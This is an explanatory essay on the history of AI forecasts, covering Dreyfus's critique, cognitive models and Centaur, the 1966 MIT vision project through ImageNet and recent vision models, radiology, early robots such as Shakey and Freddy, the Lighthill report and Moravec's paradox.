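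Dreyfus predicted more accurately than Simon what researchers could achieve in the next decade or two with the methods they had, but Papert was closer to the truth about what digital computers could ever do. Computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and go. They also now translate many ordinary texts about as well as a professional, and Dreyfus had put translation among the tasks at which he expected them to fail.

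### Digital computers or symbolic programs?

Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus by reading his claims about what digital computers cannot do as claims about computers programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. This reading fits Dreyfus's arguments, which are all about explicit rules and lists. It fits his conclusion less well, because he told researchers to look to "non-digital automata" in the long run.

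Dreyfus's arguments apply much less to neural networks, which learn by adjusting large numbers of simulated connections. Programmers don't have to list the facts that might matter. If the network is a language model and someone mentions goldenrod, the word can affect its answer even though no programmer considered that a horse might be allergic to it. Programmers also don't have to separate the essential from the inessential beforehand, because training strengthens the connections that help and weakens those that don't.

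Dreyfus had also argued that a program interpreting a sentence would face a circular problem, because the meaning of each word depends on the others, so the program would have to determine the other meanings before it could determine any one of them. A language model avoids this by giving each word a rough numerical description and revising the descriptions in many rounds, using the surrounding words each time, so it doesn't need to settle any word's meaning first.

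Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device, including a brain, but he thought this impractical because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take too long. He didn't consider a much cruder simulation that leaves out the chemistry. Claude Shannon came closer to that idea in 1961, when he imagined a computer in which groups of components performed functions but no single component had an easily described job. Shannon thought this might need new hardware, but programmers later got the same effect with software on digital computers.

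Dreyfus later contrasted two schools of AI in an essay he wrote with his brother (Dreyfus and Dreyfus). One school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, and the other took learning as its model and relied on statistics. His 1965 objections were mainly to the school that relied on logic.

One of Dreyfus's arguments applies to both schools. A computer can predict how a salt solution settles into equilibrium by solving equations step by step, but the salt solution itself doesn't solve equations. Similarly, a program that produces the same answers as a person may have reached them quite differently. This matters a good deal for the fourth prediction, because Simon and Newell wanted programs that explained human thought.

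### What became of the fourth prediction

In 1967, most psychological theories still did not take the form of programs. Simon and Newell claimed only that by 1970 their approach had "joined (or been joined by) the mainstream" of experimental psychology. They also reported that people solving problems appeared to take one step at a time, hold about seven symbols in short-term memory, and need five to ten seconds to store a new symbol in long-term memory. A program that explained human thinking would have to work within the same limits.

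Some psychologists later built cognitive architectures, programs meant to model the fixed machinery of the mind across many different tasks. One of them, Soar, is a descendant of GPS, according to University at Buffalo's *GPS* (2002). Another is ACT*, which Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) presents as an extension of Newell and Simon's framework. It consists of production rules, each of which gives a condition and the action to take when that condition holds. For example, if the goal is to add two digits and their sum is known, the action is to write down the sum. Anderson gave the elements of his theory varying strengths to account for how people improve with practice and don't always solve the same problem in the same way.

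These models are explanations in Simon and Newell's sense, because a psychologist can read the rules and check whether people follow them. With such models, the prediction about psychology partly came true, decades late. Many psychologists now test their ideas with computer models, but many theories are still stated only in words.

### Centaur

Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in *Nature* in July 2025, is an attempt to predict human behaviour across many tasks with a language model instead of hand-written rules. The researchers further trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. In a typical experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two slot machines and learns which one pays better. Centaur uses the instructions and the choices so far to estimate how likely the person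 is to choose each machine next.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had kept out of the training data, so it could not gain from the kind of adjustment that Dreyfus had criticised in GPS. Centaur predicted these people's choices better than Llama without the extra training. In nearly every experiment, it also beat the models that psychologists had built for the task. It still predicted well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, and it handled some kinds of task that were missing from its training.

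Critics accept that Centaur predicts well in such tests but doubt that it explains much about the mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues gave Centaur a test of short-term memory. People can usually repeat about seven digits, and Centaur repeated 256. The standard in Simon and Newell's review would rule out such a program as a theory of human memory, because it excluded anything people are known to be unable to do, such as very rapid arithmetic. Researchers at Zhejiang University removed the instructions from some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones, and found that Centaur often still chose much as people had under the original instructions. This suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the choices and did not always work out what the task required.

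Binz and colleagues reasonably answer that good predictions can help psychologists find explanations. If Centaur predicts a choice that a psychologist's own model gets wrong, the choice wasn't random, and there is something left to explain. They tried this on one decision-making task and produced a simple, readable model that predicted about as well as Centaur. The simple model contains the explanation, and the researchers used Centaur to work out where to look for it.

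### Language models as research participants

A company testing an advertisement wants to know what people will say about it, and may not need an explanation of how they think. It would also like to avoid paying several hundred people to respond, so researchers have tested whether language models can answer in their place.

Ziyan Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 on using three language models to repeat 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects. But when the original researchers had found no effect, the models produced one in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. That is a serious fault in a substitute for human participants, since researchers often run a study to find out whether there is an effect.

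Predicting individuals is harder than predicting averages. Suppose 60 people in 100 would answer yes to a question, and a model gives 60 yeses and 40 noes but assigns them to people at random. It gets the average right but matches people's actual answers only about 52 per cent of the time. In 2025 a group led from Columbia University built "digital twins", language models supplied with a particular person's answers to hundreds of earlier questions. Across 19 new studies, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

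On this evidence, a language model may be good enough for trying out the wording of a questionnaire or making a first guess at a result. It can't yet replace paid study participants, because researchers still need their answers to check whether the model is right. But someone could use a model to collect payments meant for participants, and the researchers would probably not notice. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that a program he had built to fill in online surveys passed 99.8 per cent of the checks that researchers use to catch careless or automated respondents.

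## Computer vision and the MIT summer project of 1966

Because people can't report how they see, researchers who wanted a machine to see had to work out the steps themselves. They had practical reasons to try. Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see* (1968) explained that even simple vision would let a machine pick up a part that was slightly out of place or notice a defect. Seymour Papert's plan to build much of a seeing machine at MIT in the summer of 1966 later became one of the most repeated stories about overconfidence in AI.

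### The plan of July 1966

Papert (1966), in *The Summer Vision Project*, proposed that the laboratory's summer workers build "a significant part of a visual system". He chose the task partly because they could work on separate pieces of it independently. A camera linked to a computer would measure the light at points in a scene through coloured filters. From these measurements, the programs would:

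- divide the picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos"
- describe the shape and surface of each region
- name the objects by matching them with a vocabulary of known ones

Papert's memo, dated 7 July, set goals for July and August. By the end of July, the system was to handle balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, with a single colour or texture on each face and a plain background. In August the group would move on to busier surfaces and backgrounds, with a cigarette pack and a cylindrical battery as examples, and then to objects such as tools and cups.

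He split the programming into ten parts and assigned them to eleven named people. Gerald Sussman would join neighbouring points with similar surfaces into regions, and Leslie Lamport would keep track of which parts of the picture the system had already examined. Others would describe each region's outline. For example, the top of a cylinder standing on a table has a smooth convex outline. The outline of its side consists of a straight line, a convex curve, another straight line and a concave curve, with opposite pieces parallel. A final program would recognise a cylinder from this description.

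### Did Minsky give vision to one student?

Szeliski's *Computer Vision* (2022) repeats the usual version of the story, in which Minsky asked an undergraduate, Sussman, to spend the summer connecting a camera to a computer and getting the computer to describe what it saw. In the xkcd webcomic *Tasks*, Minsky gives the problem to a couple of undergraduates and expects them to solve it by the end of the summer. Szeliski traces the story to a 1993 book by Daniel Crevier, but points out in a footnote that Papert actually wrote the memo and that a whole cohort of students took part.

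The memo supports some of the story. Sussman coordinated the project's meetings and had a share in four of the ten parts. But Papert didn't mention Minsky or claim that the group would solve vision in general. He hoped for a system complex enough to be "a real landmark".

Turk (2016), in *50 years of computer vision*, recalled Minsky telling a class that the group had not been so naive and had put Sussman in charge to bring in a fresh perspective. The account is second-hand, and Minsky was defending his own laboratory, but it fits the text of the memo. Even so, the plan was far too optimistic. Papert thought eight weeks might be enough to get from plain bricks to cups and tools.

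### Why the goal looked near

Papert had some reason for confidence. *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids* (Roberts, 1963), an MIT doctoral thesis, had described a program that worked out the shape and position of solid blocks from a photograph. According to *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems* (Mackworth, 1976), Roberts actually wrote two programs, one that reduced the photograph to a line drawing and another that interpreted the drawing.

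The interpreting program had three models: a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism. It could stretch, turn and move each one, and put several together to make a more complicated object. It worked in four steps:

1. Find a group of lines whose corners and faces connect in the same way as those of a model seen from some typical viewpoint.
2. Pair at least four corners in the drawing with corners of the model.
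3. Calculate how to stretch, turn and place the model so that its corners land on the paired points.
4. If the fit is good, delete the lines that the model accounts for and start again on the rest.

Stretching and turning a block changes its lengths and angles but not which corners its edges connect, so the program could use the connections to rule out most possibilities before it calculated anything.

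Nine numbers describe a block, three for its stretches, three for its angles of rotation and three for its position. The picture can supply only eight, because a small block near the camera looks the same as a large one further away. Each corner gives two numbers, its distance across the picture and its distance up, so the program needed four corners. It then worked out how far away the block was by assuming that the block rested on the ground.

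According to Mackworth, researchers worked on flat-sided solids because they thought these made up the simplest world that kept every essential part of the problem, including lighting, support and objects hiding one another. They believed that once programs could handle this world, researchers could move on to objects such as teddy bears. If that had been right, the plan to handle cups in August would have been ambitious but not absurd. But the interpreting program needed a nearly complete line drawing, and later work suggested that Roberts's simple line-finding methods usually could not produce one.

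### One picture, from brightness to objects

By 1970 the MIT group had a much better idea of what goes wrong in analysing scenes. Minsky and Papert (1969) called almost all past attempts "rather fruitless" in *1968–1969 Progress Report*. Their example was a picture of three dull white cubes, one on top of the other two, against a dark background, with a lamp above and to the right of the camera.

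The computer starts with brightness values along a line across the picture. Suppose six neighbouring values are 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0, and the differences between those are 0, 40, −40 and 0. The 40 followed by −40 marks a sudden jump. Gradual shading, such as 50, 52, 54 and 56, gives first differences of 2, 2 and 2 and second differences of 0 and 0, so it isn't marked as a jump. This is useful because a flat face is rarely equally bright all over.

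The trouble is that many things besides the edge of an object make the brightness jump. These are the features that Minsky and Papert found in the picture of the cubes:

| What the computer detected | Does it mark the edge of a cube? |
|---|---|
| Jump from a white face to the dark background | Yes |
| Highlight where two faces of a cube meet | Yes, but it is narrow, and a coarse scan easily misses it |
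| Crack between the two lower cubes | Yes |
| Reflection of the upper cube in the top of a lower one | No |
| Spot of dirt on a corner | No |
| Boundary of a shadow | No |

Even in this nearly ideal scene, half the kinds of feature were misleading. A program that measures only the brightness around a mark often can't determine which kind of feature the mark is.

A vision program next has to join the marks into lines and group the lines into objects. Adolfo Guzman, one of the people named in the 1966 memo, wrote a program called SEE that did the grouping based on the points where lines meet. If three lines meet in a Y, for example, the three regions around the point probably belong to the same object. But when an earlier program misses the line between two blocks, SEE may report one block. When one object partly hides another, the drawing lacks some of the corners that SEE depends on. Shadows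 add lines that belong to no object, and Richard Orban wrote a separate program to remove them. It caught only some of them because he designed it to avoid erasing real edges.

Even a perfect drawing can be ambiguous. Mackworth gives a drawing of a simple house that could be one solid, a pyramid sitting on a brick, or two wedges pushed together. SEE reports only the single solid. In 1971 David Huffman and Max Clowes independently found a better way to use the corners. They classified each line as an edge that sticks out, an edge that goes in, or the boundary of an object in front of something else, with the object on one side of the line or the other. These four possibilities per line give a Y-shaped corner 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but only five can occur in a world of simple solids. A line must also mean the same thing at both ends, which rules out many more. Their method could reject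 some drawings of impossible objects that SEE accepted, but it still needed somebody to supply a clean drawing.

Texture and decoration cause trouble much earlier. Brightness changes sharply at the edges of the letters and coloured bands on a cigarette pack, so a program that looks for lines finds far too many. Papert had planned to start from surfaces instead, but a uniform area also ends at the edge of every letter. He had wanted the group to tackle this problem first in August.

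Minsky and Papert thought the basic mistake was to analyse an image in a fixed sequence, from removing noise to finding edges to naming objects, with each stage passing its errors to the next. If each of five stages handles an object correctly nine times in ten, all five succeed for only 59 per cent of objects (0.9⁵), and a scene of five objects is analysed entirely correctly about 7 per cent of the time.

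They wanted later stages to be able to correct earlier ones. If the outline of a block suggested a missing edge, the program could go back and look for it in that spot, which is much easier than finding every edge in the image without guidance. This required knowledge of what was likely to be there. Their extreme example was a room with a picture on the wall. A program without information about what a picture frame means might mistake a painted ship for a real one.

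### How much of the difficulty they saw

Szeliski writes that some AI pioneers believed vision would be an easy step toward harder problems such as reasoning and planning. Minsky had a less simple view by May 1967. He told Maguire and Arnold (1967), in *Intelligent robots*, that his group did not consciously imitate people because "virtually nothing is known about human vision and visual analysis". In 1968 he told Technology Review that his group did not like to predict how far AI could go with the ideas it had.

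Both remarks came after the summer of 1966, so they can't show what he or Papert expected beforehand. Because so little was known about human vision, nobody had a sound basis for setting a date. That didn't have to make anyone pessimistic, since engineers had built aeroplanes without understanding birds very well.

The summer produced some programs. Lamport (1966) documented his that October in the 25-page *Summer Vision Programs*. Lamport, who later became famous for his work on networks of computers, says in a note on the document that he has no memory of it and that it is of no technical interest.

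In the spring of 1968, MIT demonstrated a system that could recognise blocks of various sizes and shapes and guide a mechanical arm to stack them. By early 1970, a chain of programs there could identify wedges, pyramids and rectangular blocks, while one researcher was still developing a program for scenes such as a bowl of fruit. In August 1970, four years after Papert's deadline, Griffith's *Computer Recognition of Prismatic Solids* (1970) still addressed the problem of finding the real straight edges of flat-sided solids, which was one of the first steps towards Papert's goals for July.

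### ImageNet and the comparison with people

Recognising the cigarette pack took about 33 years. In 1999 David Lowe of the University of British Columbia published a method that finds a known object in a cluttered scene by matching many small, distinctive patches. It works well on printed surfaces because the lettering, which confused programs that looked for edges, gives it many patches to match. Cups are harder because a program has to recognise ones it has never seen before, and a plain cup has few distinctive patches.

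In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that gave researchers a way to measure progress on that problem. In its main yearly contest, teams trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each program then made five guesses about each new photograph, and the result counted as an error if all five were wrong.

| Who or what labelled the photographs | Error rate |
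|---|---|
| Best program, 2011 | 25.8% |
| Best program, 2012 | 15.3% |
| Best program, 2014 | 6.7% |
| Best program, 2015 | 3.6% |
| Person with more practice | 5.1% |
| Person with less practice | 12.0% |

The winner in 2012 was a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. It passed small filters over every part of the picture, and training adjusted the numbers in the filters until the network's answers improved. Some filters learned to respond to edges without being programmed to. The network could identify an object without first determining whether each mark was a real edge. Its training pictures included objects in shadow, partly hidden or covered in writing, so it could learn which combinations of marks usually meant a cup. Microsoft's winner in 2015 was a much deeper network of the same general kind.

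The 2015 result rested on too weak a comparison to show that machines could now see better than humans, although many people took it to mean that. The human error rate of 5.1 per cent came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Another person, who had practised on only 100, made errors on 12 per cent of a smaller set. The categories included 120 breeds of dog, so a person could see an animal clearly and still not know its breed. Russakovsky and colleagues, who reported the comparison in 2015, attributed more than a third of Karpathy's errors to fine distinctions like these.

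The photographs also made the task easier, because people tend to photograph objects from familiar angles in familiar places. In 2019 Andrei Barbu's group at MIT published ObjectNet, a set of pictures of household objects in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Programs trained on ImageNet did 40 to 45 percentage points worse on it. The same year, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that a typical network would label a cat's shape with an elephant's skin as an elephant, while people called it a cat. These networks relied too much on texture, which the programs of the 1960s had been unable to handle.

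Still, for everyday photographs, machines reached Papert's goal of naming tools and cups sometime between 2012 and 2015, nearly fifty years after his target of August 1966.

### What vision models did well and badly in 2025 and 2026

Ready-made software now does all three of the jobs in the 1966 memo. Meta's SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "blue cup" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. Language models that accept pictures can also answer difficult questions about them. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions about charts, diagrams, medical scans and other images, OpenAI reported 84 per cent for GPT-5 in August 2025. Final-year students answering questions in their own subjects, with textbooks, had scored 76 to 89 per cent.

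The same kind of model can fail at things that children can do. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, people got 89 per cent right in September 2025 and the best model got 13 per cent. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best model at about 50 per cent. BabyVision, from January 2026, tests visual puzzles that need very little language, such as following a line through a tangle. Adults averaged 94 per cent, and the best model tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored about 50 per cent. Companies have released stronger models since then, so these gaps may be smaller now.

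*Vision Language Models are Biased* (An Vo and colleagues, 2025) found one reason for such failures. The researchers altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo or a fifth leg to an animal, and asked models to count these features. The models were right 17 per cent of the time on average, and when they were wrong, they usually gave the normal number. Minsky and Papert had wanted a program to use its knowledge of the world to interpret images. These models have plenty of knowledge, but they sometimes answer from it instead of from the picture.

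This matters for paid work because people often inspect things to find the unusual one. A model that describes every dog as having four legs will be right about most photographs of dogs, but a factory inspector who assumed that every part had all its screws would miss the defects they were hired to find.

### Radiologists

Radiologists examine X-rays and other scans for signs of disease, so their profession looked like one of the first that machine vision would replace. In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that neural networks would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

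Hospitals did the opposite. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress in September 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, 4 per cent more than in 2024. Radiologists' average income was $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic used more than 250 AI models in radiology and employed over 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

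Part of the explanation is that the machines were not good enough. In a test of 50 difficult cases in September 2025, radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent and GPT-5, the best model, 30 per cent. Two months later, the same group reported 51 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, above the trainees but still far below the radiologists. Programs built for one kind of scan do much better than general models, but a hospital needs a separate program for each of many diseases and types of image, and a doctor still has to handle the cases that no program covers.

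Radiologists also do much more than look at images. One study that Mousa cites found that they spend only 36 per cent of their time interpreting them. They also talk to patients and other doctors, supervise scans and teach. If a program halved the time they spend on interpretation, it would save 18 per cent of their hours, so a department of 50 could do the same work with 41. But if the amount of work grew by 5 per cent a year, the department would need all 50 again in four years.

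Machines have saved radiologists the most reading in breast cancer screening. In Sweden two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there with about 106,000 women used a program to estimate each woman's risk, and sent most of the low-risk images to only one radiologist. In 2025 the researchers reported that this reduced readings by 44 per cent and found 29 per cent more cancers. A health service could use that saving to employ fewer radiologists. In Britain the saving would more likely shorten waiting times, because the Royal College of Radiologists counted 29 per cent fewer radiologists than the country needed in 2024.

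## Robots for everyday physical work, and the Lighthill report

A machine that carries, assembles or drives has to see what is in front of it and act on it. In May 1967 the trade magazine *Electronics* described three American projects to build such a machine, the only ones its reporters, Maguire and Arnold, knew of. The builders frankly admitted that they had little working.

Only Minsky's machine at MIT could do anything yet. It picked out identical blocks with an electronic eye and stacked them into a tower using a mechanical arm with a two-finger grip. The eye measured brightness by timing how long each spot took to supply a set amount of light, so dark spots took a long time. Minsky was waiting for a new eye that would not "spend a lot of time looking at a hole". Next he wanted the machine to build a house with an arched roof from blocks of different sizes, for which it would have to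 work out whether a given block would fit in a given place.

At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), Charles Rosen and Nils Nilsson were building a motorised buggy with a television camera, a range finder and touch sensors. They planned to start by having it map a few simple shapes on a laboratory floor. They hoped later to send it down the hallway to fetch a waste basket from room K-20 and take it to room K-60, finding the rooms and the basket by itself, though Rosen wasn't sure when. He joked, "Can a dog do as well?" and added that they "could replace the mail boy, but it would be expensive."

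Rosen said his main purpose was to make machines do intelligent things, not to replace people. He said nobody really knew how to represent the real world in a computer. Storing a description of every object would take too much memory, and his group barely knew how to begin making line drawings of things. McCarthy, whose project at Stanford University was at an even earlier stage, thought a memory of 64,000 words would be enough for programming abstractions, but he wouldn't explain why. He was not worried about speed, because he said the problem was getting computers to do these things at all.

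Rosen's joke about the mail boy was a sounder forecast than many serious ones of the period. Before he had a robot that could carry mail, he expected it to cost more than the person it would replace.

### Shakey's blocks and ramps

The buggy became Shakey, named for the way it wobbled. By 1972 it could find its way through several rooms, go round obstacles and push large blocks to where an operator wanted them. In one demonstration the operator typed an order to push a block off a platform. Shakey could not climb, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up and pushed the block off.

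Shakey's best-known planning program, STRIPS, stored three lists for each action: what must be true beforehand, what stops being true, and what becomes true. Pushing a box from room A to room B requires a door between the rooms and Shakey beside the box in room A. Afterwards, Shakey and the box are no longer in A and are now in B. If Shakey starts in room C, one requirement isn't met, so STRIPS makes "Shakey is in A" a new goal and searches for an action that achieves it. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver worked backwards from goals in much the same way, but its moves weren't carried out physically. Shakey's wheels could slip, so another program had to check after each action whether the plan would still work.

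All this was much easier because the rooms contained little except plain blocks and wedges, and dark skirting boards helped the camera detect where the floor met the walls. Shakey never became a mail boy, and Hans Moravec, who built a mobile robot at Stanford in the 1970s, later wrote that on a very good day it could make and carry out such a plan over a period of hours.

### Freddy's toy car

Donald Michie's group in Edinburgh first tried simulating the world in a computer. They soon decided it would be much easier to build a robot and use the real world, according to *Robot memories* (Ambler, 2009). Their first Freddy, in 1969, was a camera pointing down at a mirror, which turned its view sideways. It stood on a small round platform that it pushed about with wheels underneath. Jean Hayes, Michie's partner at the time, called it "the arthritic Lady of Shallot".

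A later version of Freddy had a hand that hung from a fixed bridge over a large table. The hand gripped objects between two flat palms, and the table moved underneath it. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, 1973) described the robot's most ambitious task. An operator tipped the seven wooden parts of a toy car onto the table in a heap, and Freddy had to sort them out and put the car together.

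It did this in two stages. In the first, it looked for parts it could recognise and set each one down in a standard position. It treated anything it couldn't recognise as a heap, and looked for a piece sticking out that it could pull. If that failed, it grabbed at the whole heap. If that failed too, it pushed its hand through the heap to spread it out. *The Versatile Assembly Program*, a later account by Robin Popplestone, calls this last method bulldozing. The sorting program could recover from accidents and kept trying until it succeeded.

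In the second stage, however, Freddy fitted the parts together by touch alone, following a sequence of movements that a programmer had written out. It could correct small errors of position but could not recover if a part fell over.

Ambler and colleagues reported that Freddy completed the assembly about nine times in ten and took an hour or two. Working day and night, it would therefore make between 11 and 22 toy cars a day. Teaching it to recognize a new kit of half a dozen parts took about two hours, and teaching it to assemble them took at least another four. The University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)* says that making both a car and a boat from one mixed heap took about 16 hours, and attributes this to the limited computing power available to control the arm.

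Freddy also relied on favourable conditions. The parts were rigid, light in colour and small enough to pick up, and the table was dark. Each part could rest on the table in only a few ways, so the program needed to learn only a few views of it. Real factories also have parts that are shiny, oily or flexible.

The Stanford laboratory was closer to industry by then. In *The Use of Sensory Feedback in a Programmable Assembly System*, Bolles and Paul (1973) described an arm that assembled a pump, including its top and six screws. The system used vision, touch and force to correct the positions of parts and inspect the work. But programmers had planned the hand movements in advance, as they had for Freddy's assembly stage.

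### McCarthy's car

McCarthy wanted a more ambitious product, a car that would drive itself to whatever destination its passenger keyed in. Children, old people and disabled people could use it, and it could go to the shop by itself to collect an order. He required it to be safer than the best human drivers, and hoped it could travel faster and closer to other cars, since it would react more quickly and never lose concentration. A sign in his laboratory's car park warned visitors about a robot vehicle.

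He was cautious about how soon this could happen. In *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memo from that May, he wrote that nobody could promise to develop vision as good as a person's, or even a monkey's. But he thought that vision good enough to be useful in industry, in weapons and in the car was probably "within development range", meaning that a planned development programme could achieve it. He was less sure that it would be worth the cost.

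The robot vehicle in the car park shows how far off the self-driving car was. It was a small cart with bicycle wheels, and in 1979 Moravec got it to cross a room full of chairs without help in about five hours. The cart moved a metre, stopped for ten to fifteen minutes while the computer processed the camera's images, and then moved another metre. At that pace, driving ten miles would take several months.

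### Lighthill's three categories

British AI researchers depended on the Science Research Council for funding, and it was receiving more and more applications from them. Edinburgh also wanted an expensive American computer, the DEC System 10. The council asked for an outsider's opinion from Sir James Lighthill, a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge who was famous for his work on fluid flow. He spent two months reading and talking to people. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey, written in July 1972, and four replies.

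He divided AI into three categories.

| Category | What he put in it | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced automation | Machines to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products | Worth doing. Some respectable results, but fewer than people had hoped for |
| B: Building robots | Machines that imitate human abilities without doing useful work, such as block-stackers and chess programs | Deeply discouraging |
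| C: Computer-based study of the nervous system | Models of the brain and of behaviour | Worth doing. The main benefit had gone to psychology |

The letter B also stood for "bridge". Researchers often justified their robots by saying the work would help both automation and the study of the brain. Lighthill thought that if robot work did not help both fields, AI was not really one subject. The council could then judge automation projects as engineering and brain models as biology, and robots would have no separate claim on its money.

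He then argued that the bridge was failing. Programs used a discouraging amount of computer time to tell apart everyday objects of very different shapes on a plain background. The engineering needed to coordinate an eye and a hand was "repellingly formidable", even at the level an octopus can learn. Some of the researchers had told him there was negligible hope of approaching human skill. He also suggested, without much evidence, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth.

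### The argument from combinatorial explosion

Lighthill attributed all these disappointments to a general problem he called the combinatorial explosion. Minsky had described the same problem in searching for chess moves. Lighthill applied it to the large store of knowledge that a program with broad abilities needs, because the number of ways to combine the items grows far faster than the number of items.

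The seven parts of Freddy's car kit can be put together in 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 5,040 different orders. Adding the six parts of the toy ship raises the number to more than 6 billion. A program that tried a thousand orders a second would take about five seconds to try all the orders for the car and 72 days for the two kits combined. Freddy didn't need to search because a programmer had told it the order.

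Lighthill thought every success in AI had depended on people's knowledge of the particular problem. Chess programs played like experienced amateurs because people had worked out how the programs should judge a position, and a program called DENDRAL could infer the structure of chemicals because its builders had studied the chemistry in great detail. Programs meant to solve problems in general had always disappointed. He concluded that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever", and expected progress over the next 25 years to come from specialists who knew a great deal about one practical problem.

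Lighthill's evidence was strong for the methods of the day. It also applied to Edinburgh's later work on programming assembly robots. According to the University of Edinburgh, researchers in the mid-1980s tried to make a program reason about small errors in the sizes of parts and in the robot's movements, but the attempt failed because of a combinatorial explosion.

But the argument rules out less than Lighthill suggested. It shows that no program can try every combination, but a program might learn shortcuts that people would otherwise have to supply. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, made a similar point in his reply. He admitted that nobody yet knew how to make a program develop its own shortcuts, but he called Lighthill's pessimism about large stores of knowledge "almost an act of faith".

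### The replies

Michie had the most to lose, and he attacked the survey's methods as well as its conclusions. Lighthill's list of 50 names included McCarthy, Minsky and Nilsson, but Michie said Lighthill had only read their work and had not asked for their opinions. He also complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see the robot. If this is right, it is a serious fault in a survey that criticized robots most harshly.

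Michie's main argument was that a robot is test equipment, like a wind tunnel. The bridge between aeroplanes and the study of birds is aerodynamics, not the wind tunnels used to test it. He wanted robots to be used to test a theory of intelligence in the same way. Michie more or less conceded the comparison's obvious weakness, which is that aerodynamics existed while the theory of intelligence was "at a primitive stage".

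Sutherland gave a better reason for building the robots. Someone who types a description of a scene into a computer has already done most of the work of interpreting it, usually without noticing. Researchers have to deal with the parts of the job they would otherwise do for the machine only when it takes its information directly from the world and acts on it. They had not realised how messy ordinary pictures were until they tried to write programs to interpret them. Sutherland wanted the B in Lighthill's category B to stand for basic research.

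Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, broadly agreed with Lighthill. He doubted that there was much research that fell between studying intelligent people and making useful machines, unless researchers wanted to make machines do "complicated and useless things".

McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory debated Lighthill on BBC television in June 1973. In his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy objected that Lighthill's three categories had no place for AI's main aim, the study of how problems can be solved, whether by a person or a machine. He also said, correctly, that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Shannon and Minsky had both written about it. McCarthy accepted, though, that some people had briefly been too optimistic about escaping it.

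Lighthill had pointed out that ordinary control engineering, without AI, could already land a large airliner, and that regulators had demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy answered that this worked because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position and somebody had guaranteed a clear, straight runway. He said that landing on a dirt strip with cows and potholes would need AI, and that driving a car in uncontrolled surroundings would need it too and was harder still. He admitted that AI was "not nearly ready" for such driving.

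McCarthy also criticized his own field for what he called the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works or what anyone has learned from it.

### What happened to the money

Lighthill's published report made no detailed recommendations about spending. But according to the overview printed with Lighthill and colleagues, it caused a massive, almost decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council. The next big effort grew out of a meeting in September 1982 and became part of the Alvey Programme, a government computing research scheme.

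By 1975 the Freddy researchers described Michie's Department of Machine Intelligence as "now defunct", but they carried on in the university's Department of Artificial Intelligence. Ambler recalls that Freddy eventually got its DEC computer and ran until 1980, when a commercial robot arm, a Unimation PUMA, replaced it.

It is hard to say how much of the decline Lighthill caused. Sutherland, who defended the subject, thought most British work was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He advised against spending a large sum such as £1 million at once, because Britain had too few good researchers to use it.

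The report's forecasts held up fairly well until the end of the century. No general-purpose robot appeared, and specialists in vision, speech and robotics increasingly worked separately. Lighthill was too pessimistic about some narrow tasks. He thought getting machines to read handwriting was completely out of reach, but by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the amounts on millions of cheques a day. Those networks had learned from examples, and the same general approach later reunited the separate specialities.

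### Moravec's paradox

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He wasn't the first to notice it. Minsky and Papert had compared their programs unfavourably with small children in 1970, and Lighthill had made a similar comparison with an octopus. Moravec is remembered for it partly because he offered an explanation.

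Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years. Those that did it badly tended to die young, so natural selection improved the parts of the brain responsible. People use these parts without being aware of it, which is why picking up a cup seems to take no thought. Moravec guessed that abstract reasoning was less than 100,000 years old. Evolution would have had little time to improve it, so people are still bad at it and find it hard. It should therefore be easier for a program to beat people at chess than for a robot to match them at seeing and moving.

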